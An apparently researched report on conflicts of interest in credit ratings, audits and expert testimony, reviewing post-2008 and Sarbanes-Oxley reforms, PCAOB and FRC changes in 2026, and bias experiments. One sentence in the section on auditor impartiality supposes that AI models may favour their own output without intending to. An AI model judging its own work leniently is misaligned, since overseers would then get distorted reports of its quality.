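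Dodd-Frank also called for disclosure of the ratings that issuers solicit, which should largely prevent ratings shopping if the agencies are honest. But of the AAA CDOs rated by Moody's or S&P, 84.7% by value already had ratings from both, and those ratings were still inflated. Griffin and colleagues therefore want agencies to publish their assumptions, their fees and every departure from the model, so that anyone could calculate the adjustment on a new deal without waiting to see whether it fails.

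A third approach is to make ratings matter less. In December 2011, US bank regulators proposed removing external ratings from bank capital rules, as Dodd-Frank required. Cole and Cooley's argument supports this approach because they blame the regulatory use of ratings more than the payment model. Banks that want to hold less capital would have less reason to seek inflated ratings, but the change would not help an investor who simply trusts the grade.

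The most direct separation measure would have taken the choice of agency away from the issuer. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to study a system for assigning agencies to structured deals, and the SEC published its report in December 2012. Griffin and colleagues noted a few months later that some observers expected little reform to follow, and issuers still choose their agencies. Assignment should weaken the favours to large clients and the pressure to match a competitor, because a banker could no longer threaten to switch agencies. Assignment would not correct a model that underestimates how often defaults happen together. None of the studies above observed a market with assigned agencies, so the size of the benefit is a prediction.

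The European Union tried to encourage competition between agencies, which Griffin and colleagues warn could lower quality unless other safeguards are in place. The CDO evidence and the Fitch study support this warning, at least where the new competitors also depend on issuers. In 2013 the EU added a rotation rule for securities built from other securitised debt. An agency could generally rate new deals backed by one originator's assets for no more than four years. Rotation reduces the future business an agency can win by being generous, so an agency near the end of its term has less reason to protect the relationship. But it also has less time to use what it has learned, and the issuer still selects the next agency.

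### Private ratings held by insurers

Almost every method in these studies requires a published rating. Researchers compared S&P with Moody's on the same bond, followed public downgrades, or looked at prices. When an insurer holds privately rated debt to maturity, outsiders have none of this evidence, so they cannot easily tell whether the agency was generous.

The insurer may not object to an inflated grade either, since it gains from holding less capital. Efing and Hau note that a bank in this position may know about the error and be complicit in it. When the buyer is an insurer, its policyholders bear the risk.

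Insurance regulators are better placed to check, because they can see the ratings and value the debt themselves. To find out whether the smaller agencies' higher grades were wrong, they could record both sets of grades when an insurer buys the debt, then follow the debt until it is repaid or defaults. They would need to include debt that insurers sell or restructure, because a loan with new terms can avoid a formal default and still cost the insurer money.

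## Statistical studies of audits before and after Sarbanes-Oxley

Rating agencies still work under much the same commercial terms as before 2008, so researchers have had few chances to study the effects of different terms. Audits offer better evidence because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed most of the terms on which auditors of US public companies work. Studies since then give fairly good evidence that public inspection improved audits. The evidence on rotation is mixed, and consulting fees were less strongly linked to bad audits than the Enron case would suggest.

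### What the Act changed

Title I of the Act created the PCAOB, and Title II contains most of the independence rules, according to the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives. Section 301 concerns the company's own directors.

| Section | Rule |
|---|---|
| 101–109 | The PCAOB registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms |
| 201 | An auditor may not sell certain other services to a company it audits |
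| 202 | The company's audit committee must approve any other services in advance |
| 203 | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave the account after five years |
| 206 | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance staff worked on that audit for the firm within the past year |
| 301 | An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor |

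Section 201 bans auditors from providing audit clients with services that include bookkeeping, financial information system design, asset valuation and internal auditing, according to a Pressbooks textbook. Auditors could continue providing these services until May 2004 under contracts that existed in May 2003, according to FindLaw. The ban would have prevented Andersen from doing Enron's internal audits. But an auditor may still tell a client how the accounting rules would treat a planned deal, so it can end up judging its own advice.

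The audited company still pays its auditor. Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley moved control of the audit contract from management to the board's audit committee, which helps only if the directors on that committee want a strict audit. Enron had an audit committee before the law passed, and the committee was content with Andersen, the company's auditor.

Public companies also fund most of the PCAOB. The SEC (2026) approved a $306.0 million fee to support the board in 2026. Public companies pay $280.3 million of it, and brokers and dealers pay the rest. This arrangement is less worrying than an audit fee because a company cannot withhold the money or hire a different inspector.

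### Consulting fees

From early 2001 the SEC required companies to disclose how much they paid their auditors for audits and for other work, so researchers could test whether consulting fees made auditors more lenient.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, studied accruals at about 3,000 companies. Accruals are the differences between a company's profit and its cash flow that arise when accountants record income or costs before or after money changes hands. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be from figures such as its sales and equipment. If the actual accruals are much larger or smaller than the estimate, management may have manipulated the accounts. Frankel and colleagues found that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors had larger gaps between actual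 and estimated accruals, and were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts.

However, a fast-growing company may buy more consulting and also have unusual accruals for innocent reasons. In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted accruals for each company's performance and found no systematic evidence that nonaudit fees had made auditors more lenient.

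*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined "going-concern" warnings, which the auditor rather than the company decides to issue. An auditor must add this warning to its report when it has substantial doubt that a company will survive the next year. Managers dislike the warnings because they alarm lenders. Among more than 1,100 financially distressed companies, the study found no significant link between the fees an auditor earned and its willingness to issue a first warning. DeFond and colleagues suggested that fear of lawsuits and damage to reputation outweighed the fees, as Reynolds and Francis had argued about large clients.

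As in the comparison of Andersen with its rivals, the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If half of 1,150 distressed companies bought a lot of consulting and 8% of all the companies received a warning, the difference would be statistically significant only if the heavy buyers' auditors were about a third less likely to issue a warning than the other companies' auditors.

In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) came closest to testing the ban itself. They used confidential data from large audit firms on fees for each type of service from 1995 to 2000 to compare companies that later restated their accounts with similar companies that did not. Fees for information-system design and internal auditing, two of the services Congress banned, had no significant link with restatements. Companies that bought more tax services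 from their auditor restated less often, perhaps because the tax work informed the audit. Only fees for unspecified services were associated with more restatements, mainly at larger companies.

Restatements could miss some of the worst audits, because if consulting makes an auditor lenient, it may also make the auditor slow to insist on a correction. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that these services routinely corrupted audits.

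These findings are consistent with the Enron evidence. If consulting fees ruined ten audits out of a thousand, the averages would barely change, even though one of the ten might be of a company the size of Enron. A ban could still be worthwhile to guard against rare disasters, particularly if other firms can supply the same services at little extra cost. But the studies give no reason to think that the Sarbanes-Oxley ban made the typical audit much more accurate.

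### Changing the partner

A partner who has worked with the same managers for many years may trust them too much and may be embarrassed to reverse an earlier judgement. Section 203 therefore requires a new partner every five years. The new partner lacks that history with the managers but also knows less about the company, so audits could get better or worse. The audit firm keeps the client, so rotation doesn't reduce the future fees that DeAngelo thought gave management its bargaining power.

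The most favourable evidence comes from China. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used data on audit adjustments, the changes an auditor makes to a company's draft accounts before publication. Investors normally see only the final version. Lennox and colleagues found significantly more adjustments in the departing partner's last year before a mandatory rotation and in the new partner's first year after it.

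The increase in adjustments in a partner's first year fits the idea that a new partner notices things the previous one missed. The increase in the last year suggests that departing partners correct more because a successor will soon read their files. If so, rotation works partly because partners know their work will be re-inspected. The rule sets the date of the change, so this result is more convincing than one based on partners who left early, perhaps after a dispute with the client. The companies could also have submitted worse drafts in those two years, but there is no obvious reason why they would.

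In the United States, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) found much less, using PCAOB data on which partner led each audit and how many hours it took. Audit quality did not decline on average over a partner's term, and there was little sign of a benefit from a new partner after a five-year rotation. Fees rose and hours fell during the term. Audit firms also seemed to work hard to prevent disruption when partners changed, for example by planning the succession.

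The studies used different measures, which may explain part of their disagreement. An auditor can correct a draft in any year, but the public signs of a bad audit, such as a restatement, are rare and may never appear. The PCAOB was also inspecting audits by the time of the American data, so US partners already expected an outsider to read some of their files. A second reader would matter less to them than to a partner who expected no other reader.

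### Changing the firm

Requiring companies to change audit firms periodically would reduce their bargaining power over the auditor. In the earlier example, each year with an established client is worth $50,000 to the auditor. Ignoring interest, an auditor that expects to stay ten more years could lose $500,000 by upsetting management. If the law requires it to leave after one more year, it could lose only $50,000.

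Sarbanes-Oxley did not require companies to change audit firms periodically, but section 207 ordered a study of compulsory rotation. The General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, surveyed audit firms and large companies for *Public Accounting Firms* (2003). Nearly all the largest audit firms expected an audit to cost over 20% more in a new auditor's first year than in later years. Most also thought that changing auditors increased the risk of missing a serious error early on. The office concluded that compulsory rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, and recommended waiting to see how well the Act's other rules worked. Its evidence was mostly the opinions of firms that would lose clients under rotation and companies that would pay for it. The PCAOB reopened the question in 2011 and later dropped it.

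Since 1975, Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years. Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that a new firm worked about a sixth more hours in its first year but charged about a sixth less. It then more than recovered the discount through higher fees, which is the pattern DeAngelo described. The quality of the accounts appeared to be lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

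A second Italian study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016), is more encouraging. Auditors in Italy served three-year terms and had to be replaced after the third. The study found that they became more conservative in their final term, when they had less future business to protect and knew that a competitor would soon examine their work. Together, the two findings suggest a trade-off between knowledge and independence, since auditors know least about a company when they start and have little business left to lose by the time they know it well.

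The European Union adopted a looser version of the rule in 2014, and it took effect in June 2016. Listed companies, banks and insurers must change auditors after ten years. Member states may allow 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. Fees for permitted non-audit services may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. Britain kept similar rules when it left the EU, so its largest companies must invite bids every ten years and change auditors after 20.

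The EU phased in mandatory auditor rotation by tenure. Companies whose auditors had served longest by 2014 had to replace them from 2020, and a second group followed from 2023. Researchers can compare companies affected at different times, but the comparison is imperfect because a company that has kept one auditor for 30 years may differ in many ways from one that changed recently.

### Why the Act's total effect is hard to measure

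If audits were clearly better in 2005 than in 2001, several changes could explain the improvement. The consulting ban, partner rotation and new inspections all began between those years. Section 302 made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, and section 404 made auditors examine larger companies' internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors. The remaining audit firms had seen Andersen collapse after a scandal. Investors were more suspicious after Enron and would probably have demanded more careful audits even without a new law.

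To isolate one cause, researchers usually compare the companies it affected with similar companies it did not. Most of the Act applied to every US public company at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The rules may also have changed each other's effects. A new partner has more reason to reopen an old judgement if an inspector might read the file, so the combined effect of rotation and inspection may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

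Researchers have learned more about single provisions that applied to some companies and not others. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands were at first exempt from section 404. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below that threshold. Those that had to comply reported earnings more conservatively but paid much higher audit fees, and on balance compliance reduced the market value of small companies. These results cover only section 404 at small companies, so they don't show whether the Act as a whole was worth its cost.

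### Inspections that reached some auditors first

Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, audit firms reviewed one another. Public inspections replaced these reviews in stages, and some foreign governments blocked the inspections. Researchers can therefore compare inspected auditors with uninspected ones. The rest of the Act lacks such comparison groups.

In an invented example, the PCAOB inspects firm A in 2004 and firm B in 2006. In 2003, 10% of each firm's clients publish accounts with a serious error. By 2005, the share falls to 7% for firm A and 9% for firm B. The scandals and the Act's other rules affected both firms, so firm B's drop of one percentage point is an estimate of their effect. Inspection then accounts for the other two points of firm A's drop. If firm B's error rate also falls sharply after its inspection, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation.

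This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two firms would have followed the same trend without inspections. That assumption would be wrong if the PCAOB had first inspected firms that were already improving faster. Researchers cannot prove the assumption, but they can check whether the trends were similar before inspections began.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied the blocked inspections. The PCAOB is supposed to be able to inspect any auditor of an SEC-registered company, including foreign firms, but some governments did not let it inspect auditors in their countries. Each government's decision applied to the whole country and was not about the quality of any one company's audit.

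Before the inspection regime began, there were no observable differences between the auditors who would be open to inspection and those who would not. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection more often issued going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in companies' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The pattern held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

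The increase in warnings shows that auditors became stricter, but it does not establish whether their judgments became more accurate. The drop in earnings manipulation is more reassuring because it concerns the accounts themselves, although researchers can only estimate how much manipulation occurs.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* by DeFond and Lennox (2017) addresses this problem more directly. There were good reasons to expect inspections to fail. The PCAOB does not choose audits at random, so correcting the faults it finds might do little for a firm's other audits. DeFond and Lennox point out that firms might also resist, because more work leads to higher fees and more adverse opinions, and both make clients more likely to dismiss their auditor. Inspection is meant to counter this same commercial pressure.

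But when inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later issued more adverse opinions on companies' controls. It issued more of these opinions to companies whose accounts were wrong at the time, so it was stricter with companies that deserved it. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with the firms doing more work.

Inspection also seems to affect audits that the inspectors have no authority to inspect. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign audit firms' clients in 55 countries, including only companies not listed in the United States. A firm's first PCAOB inspection improved its audits of these companies, beyond any effect of knowing that an inspection might come. The firms had presumably changed their general methods instead of improving only the audits that the PCAOB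 could inspect.

### Whether investors believed the accounts

A change in auditing might satisfy inspectors without making investors trust the accounts any more than before. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested this with share prices. If investors trust a company's reported profit, an unexpectedly good or bad figure should move its share price further. Gipper and colleagues measured the surprise as the difference between the company's annual earnings per share and the median analyst forecast. They then estimated

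price change = a + b × surprise

over the three days around each announcement, after allowing for general market movements. The number b is the earnings response coefficient, and a higher b suggests that investors find the figures more credible. The effect of inspection is the change in b for companies with inspected auditors, minus the change in b for the comparison group.

The large audit firms were inspected first, on a limited basis in 2003 and fully from 2004. Gipper and colleagues compared 4,289 US companies that used these firms with 579 foreign companies that traded on US exchanges but whose auditors were not included in the first inspections. The foreign companies still had to obey most of the Act, so the comparison helps separate the effect of inspection from the effects of the other rules.

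Before inspections, a 1% earnings surprise moved the share price of a US company by about 3.7%. In the most cautious estimate, inspections raised this to 4.4%, an increase of nearly a fifth. The change was weak after the limited inspections and clearer after the full ones, as we would expect if inspections caused it. The two groups had also followed similar trends before the inspections.

Foreign companies are an imperfect comparison, because a scandal in the US may worry investors in American companies more than investors in foreign ones. Gipper and colleagues therefore ran a second test using only US companies with small auditors. The PCAOB inspects auditors with 100 or fewer public clients once every three years, so some waited much longer than others for their first inspection. Share prices again responded more strongly to earnings after the company's auditor had been inspected. This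 sample was much smaller, at 1,338 annual observations, but the timing of the inspections hardly overlapped with that of the Act's other rules.

The evidence also counted against two other explanations. The increase was not largest among Andersen's former clients, though it should have been if investors were simply recovering from Enron. It was larger among companies exempt from the section 404 internal control audits than among those subject to them, though it should have been smaller if those audits were responsible.

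The study measures what investors believed, and investors can be wrong, as buyers of CDOs were when they trusted AAA ratings. Gipper and colleagues describe their work as a joint test of whether oversight changed audits and whether investors noticed. They do not estimate whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an adviser to it, although the board did not fund the study. The result is most persuasive alongside the work of Lamoreaux and of DeFond and Lennox, who used different measures and found improvements in the audits themselves.

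### The inspector under new management

The PCAOB that these studies evaluated has changed a great deal since 2025. The House of Representatives voted that year to abolish it in a larger bill, but the Senate removed the proposal. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members, leaving one member of the previous board (SEC, 2026). Logothetis had retired from Ernst & Young in 2019 after forty years. The SEC also cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. In November the PCAOB approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about 12% below the 2025 level.

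The inspection results that the PCAOB published in August 2026 for the largest audit firms were the best in recent years. The usual measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors can fault poor work even when the accounts are correct, as Aobdia notes in a study that compares inspectors' findings with academic measures of audit quality.

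| Year of inspection | Four largest firms together | Ernst & Young |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts these figures in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Continuing the earlier trend would have given a rate of faulty audits of 14% to 17%. The PCAOB inspected about 64 audits at each firm, so Ernst & Young went from roughly 18 faulty audits to three, far too large a change to be luck. The PCAOB published a staff study of the reasons when results improved the year before, but not this time.

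Kramer also noticed that all four reports had the same date in 2025, whereas in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May to 22 July, with Ernst & Young's last. A firm can challenge a draft report before publication, first with the board and then with the SEC. He thinks the most plausible explanation for the delays is that firms persuaded the board to remove some findings. But the process is confidential, and Kramer admits that his explanation is speculation based on other speculation.

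The failure rate could also fall because the PCAOB inspected a different mix of audits, even if neither auditing nor the inspectors' standards changed. The published figures cannot distinguish between these explanations, because more lenient inspection and more careful auditing would both lower the rate. Restatements over the next few years may help settle the question. Audit committees could learn more sooner, since they can ask their auditors which findings were in the draft report but not the final one.

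Logothetis also wants PCAOB inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). The board's new standard for those systems takes effect on 15 December 2026 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). In June the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their systems (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

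A good system can improve every audit at a firm, including the many that inspectors never review. But reviewing a system is not a backcheck, because nobody repeats the auditor's work on a particular set of accounts. Andersen's partners decided to keep Enron as a client in February 2001 partly because Andersen appeared to have the right people and processes. The favourable studies also cover a regime in which inspectors opened individual audit files, so they are weaker evidence for a regime that relies more on procedures.

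Penalties may change as well. According to Umesh, the PCAOB's plan for 2026 to 2030 directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm. This is a sensible way to use a smaller budget, but it gives up part of the advantage of inspection, which lets regulators punish a bad audit before anyone has lost money. The SEC has meanwhile set up its own group to pursue auditors, and National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the SEC may take over as the main enforcer. One argument for this is speed, because an appeal to the SEC automatically suspends a PCAOB penalty. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* accepts that the SEC will sometimes be able to act faster.

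Investors are also losing a channel inside the PCAOB. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks.

### Britain abandons its audit bill

Britain had its own audit scandals, including the collapse of the retailer BHS and, in January 2018, of the construction company Carillion. In response, the government planned a bill to replace the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), with a new body with stronger legal powers. *Regulation Regression* (Grogan-Fenn, 2026) explains that the bill would also have treated some large private companies as public-interest entities, whose audits receive more scrutiny, and tried to reduce companies' dependence on the four largest audit firms.

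The UK government dropped the Audit Reform Bill in January 2026. Ministers said that it would raise costs for businesses, that Parliament had little time, and that audits had improved since Carillion, according to Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform*. A week earlier, Richard Moriarty, the head of the FRC, had urged the government to pass the reforms in "peacetime" instead of waiting for the next scandal. He still welcomed the government's promise to put the FRC on a full statutory footing. City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to ‘avoid’ costs on firms* reports that this would fill gaps in the regulator's power to obtain information.

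There is some evidence that audits have improved. The FRC's July 2026 review concluded that audit quality was improving but uneven (Umesh, 2026, *FRC publishes ARAQ 2026, reports audit quality improving but uneven*). But the improvement happened while the FRC was inspecting audit files closely and the firms faced the threat of legislation, so it is a weak argument for relaxing either. The ICAEW, the accountants' own professional body, called the gains fragile.

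The FRC is moving in the same direction as the PCAOB. In March it announced that supervision would focus mainly on each firm's quality management system, with more attention to riskier firms and audits (City AM, *Regulator unveils major overhaul to its audit supervision*). It still reviews individual audit files, and based its July review on both these and the firms' quality management systems (FRC 2026). If the two regulators shift at different speeds, researchers may be able to compare them, much as Lamoreaux compared countries that admitted inspectors with those that did not.

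## Laboratory experiments on paid judgement

The economic models assume that auditors know the right answer and weigh the gain from misreporting it against the risk of exposure. Inspections and penalties deter auditors like these. But if self-interest changes what auditors believe, the lenient verdict looks correct to them, and they don't think they are misreporting anything. Laboratory experiments can test for this by asking people what they privately think and paying them for accurate answers.

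### The argument that auditors cannot be impartial

Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997), in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, argue that auditors very rarely collude with clients on purpose. In their view, bias usually enters while auditors are forming a judgement, before they report anything. If so, a professional code that forbids auditors to "knowingly misrepresent facts" fails to address most of the problem. Because such bias needs no intention, it could also arise in AI models that favour their own output.

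The main evidence comes from experiments by Loewenstein and others that used a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant, read the same reports and depositions, and predicted how much an impartial judge had awarded. They gained nothing by exaggerating, because the judge had already ruled and the other side would not see their prediction. Plaintiffs still predicted substantially larger awards than defendants did.

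The researchers then tried to remove the bias. Paying participants for accurate predictions had no measurable effect, and neither did having them write an essay in favour of the other side. When the researchers explained the bias in detail, participants expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. Assigning the roles only after everyone had read the case reduced the bias substantially, and almost all the pairs then quickly agreed on damages. This suggests that people interpret evidence differently once they have a side and cannot easily undo that afterwards, which may also apply to auditors, since they know who their client is before they examine the accounts.

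Bazerman and colleagues think that auditing makes the bias worse for three reasons. An auditor knows the managers whom an adverse opinion would hurt, but not the investors who would lose money from a wrongly favourable one. The auditor could lose the client soon, whereas any lawsuit would come much later. Accounting rules also often allow more than one answer.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) suggest in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that small concessions may also build on one another. In the first year, an auditor might approve a practice at the edge of the rules. A year later the client goes slightly further, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier approval. By the third year the accounts clearly break the rules, and by the fourth the auditor and client are hiding what they did. This is a hypothesis, not a finding, but it resembles Andersen's position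 in early 2001, when rejecting the Raptors would have meant disowning its own advice.

The word "impossibility" is too strong for the evidence from the lawsuit experiments, which show an average tendency among people with a side to defend. Some people may resist that tendency, and it may often be too weak to change an audit opinion.

### Auditors with an imaginary client

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the argument on 139 professional auditors. Each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sporting-goods retailer sold $1.28 million of memberships, two-thirds of it for lifetime memberships, and counted all the money as that year's income. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them to audit it, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had hired them to examine it.

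Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. When Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore first described the experiment in 2002, Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession* reported that the company's auditors were "30 percent more likely" to approve, which sounds larger than a gap of eight percentage points. Nine participants withdrew their answers, leaving only about 65 in each group, so the true gap could plausibly be from half a point to 15 points.

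The experiment could measure leniency but not accuracy, because the cases had no agreed answers. It also had no neutral group for comparison. Part of the gap could therefore come from the auditors working for an investor, who may have been too cautious because investors fear buying into a bad company.

The participants had unusual reasons to be careful. All of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its conviction, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They rejected the proposed accounting nearly three-quarters of the time, but the imaginary client still affected their judgements.

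Moore and colleagues also varied the order of the questions. Auditors normally react to figures the client has prepared, and people may accept someone else's biased proposal more readily than they would make one themselves. Some participants therefore worked out the right figures before judging the company's. This did not significantly change how often they approved the accounts or significantly reduce the client's influence.

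### Private estimates with a reward for accuracy

In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues recruited 224 people, mostly in their twenties, through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. Participants worked in groups of four, made up of a company's buyer, its seller and an agent for each. Everyone received the same information. The buyer and the seller each wrote a valuation, each agent endorsed or revised their client's valuation, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

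Each agent also gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. Eight professors of accounting and finance had put it at $14 million, and an agent who came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3. The average private estimates were:

| Experiment | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pay schemes | $9.8m | $17.6m | $7.8m |
| Flat fee, three degrees of acquaintance | $11.3m | $16.5m | $5.2m |

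In the pay experiment, some agents received a flat $9. Others earned more if their side got a better price, or could hope for up to $10 of further business from the buyer or seller they advised. The gap did not differ significantly between the pay schemes. Even agents on the flat fee, who gained nothing by helping their side, favoured it.

This experiment is good evidence that having a side can bias people without a financial reward, but weak evidence that pay makes no difference. It divided only 56 agents among six combinations of role and pay. By a rough calculation, a difference between two pay schemes would have been statistically significant only if one widened the gap by about $8 million more than the other, which is about as large as the entire gap.

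In the flat-fee experiment, some agents never met their principal (the person they worked for), some sat next to them, and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. Closer acquaintance had no significant effect on the agents' bias. Agents who never met their principals were biased towards them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

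Agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. In the pay experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by an average of $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the flat-fee experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only 25% were. Agents who had knowingly biased their private estimate should have declined the bet, so the bets are evidence against deliberate misreporting.

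The gap could have other explanations. Agents may have wanted to look consistent, because the experimenter could see both reports. They had also read their own side's valuation before making an estimate, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. This tendency cannot explain the whole gap, because the agents' roles still had a significant effect after Moore and colleagues controlled for the valuations.

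### Forensic experts on opposite sides

In US courts, the prosecution and the defence can each hire a psychologist or psychiatrist to assess how dangerous an offender is. It is hard to tell from real cases whether being hired changes the expert's opinion, because lawyers look for experts who already favour their side (Association for Psychological Science, *Predicting Sexual Crime*). Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* by deceiving 108 practising experts.

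Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which researchers offered free training in two standard risk tests to experts who would later score offenders' files for $100 each. A retired lawyer then told half the experts that he was working for the prosecution and the other half that he was working for the defence, and briefed each group for about 15 minutes. Everyone scored the same three main files, and only four people guessed that the case was invented.

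One test was the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits on which a score of 30 or more usually signals danger. On average, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher than those who thought they were working for the defence. Murrie and colleagues then compared every possible pair of opposing experts. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. The gap was smaller on the other test, the Static-99R, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement.

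The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

Both sides offered the same fee whatever the score, so the fee cannot explain the gap. Some experts may have hoped for more work, but loyalty to a side seems the simpler explanation. Most of the experts did not recognise this loyalty in themselves. When asked who was most vulnerable to it, public-sector experts named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

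### How selection adds to loyalty

In real trials, lawyers choose experts, but experts can also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whether they would work on death-penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for anyone. Nobody would refuse only the defence. These are survey answers, and most respondents did not discriminate between the sides, but even a few committed experts matter if lawyers know who they are.

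Field data combine the two effects. According to Palo Alto University, an early study of sexual-predator trials found that opposing experts' PCL-R scores for the same offender agreed at only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences favoured the side that had hired the expert. Some of this gap probably comes from hiring sympathetic experts and some from their loyalty once hired.

Assigning auditors and rating agencies at random would stop a preparer from picking a lenient one. It would not necessarily remove loyalty, because Murrie and colleagues assigned their experts at random and still found a large gap. Auditors and agencies would also need to stop regarding the preparer as their client.

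Not every experiment finds that experts favour the side that hires them. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse while imagining that they worked for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Their ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly by role, although those imagining they worked for the defence gave the lowest ratings on average.

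The defence's experts relied more on evidence against the allegation than the experts on the alleged victim's side did. A structured method for comparing explanations did not significantly change this. But the participants' hiring letters also stressed different facts depending on the side, so some participants may have been influenced by this information rather than by loyalty. Otzipka and Volbert add that one earlier team induced bias with letters from opposing sides, but another team tried the same materials and did not.

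### Letting investors choose or pay

The most direct way to reduce an auditor's loyalty to managers is to have someone else hire the auditor. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, tested this in experiments that measured violations of independence directly. Violations were less common when investors, instead of managers, had the power to hire and fire the auditor. This supports changing who selects the auditor, but it does not separate the effect of selection from the effect of money, because whoever can fire an auditor also controls its future fees.

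Investors can also benefit from inaccurate ratings, as the SEC staff warned about influential subscribers. Tang, Peytcheva and Li tested whether such interests affect ratings in an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*. They adapted a method that Jollineau, Tanlu and Winn had used in 2014 to evaluate remedies for rating-agency failures. Graduate business students received the output of a rating model and learned whether their agency's most important client had invested in the rated company (a long position) or bet against it (a short position). The students gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ratings when it was short.

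The students were less biased when they knew that the rated company's other investors were sophisticated. Scrutiny by people outside the contract therefore seems to help. Investors can scrutinise S&P's ratings in a similar way by comparing them with those of Egan-Jones. But Egan-Jones has had conflicts of interest too. When the SEC penalised the agency in 2013, it said that staff knew some clients' positions and that this information had reached the founder, who was also the main analyst, at least three times.

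The students' experiment varied the client's interest but not the payment model, so it shows that investor-pays ratings can be biased, but not whether they are more or less biased than issuer-pays ratings. A simple precaution would be to hide clients' positions from the analysts.

### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosure relies on users to know how much to discount the checker's verdict, since it doesn't change how the checker is chosen or paid. *Independence in Appearance and in Fact* (2004) studied the disclosure of auditors' non-audit fees in an experimental market and found that it made the market less efficient when the fees gave a false impression of the auditor's independence. For example, an auditor may sell a company a lot of consulting and still judge its accounts strictly. Investors who see the fees may then distrust an accurate opinion and pay too little for the shares.

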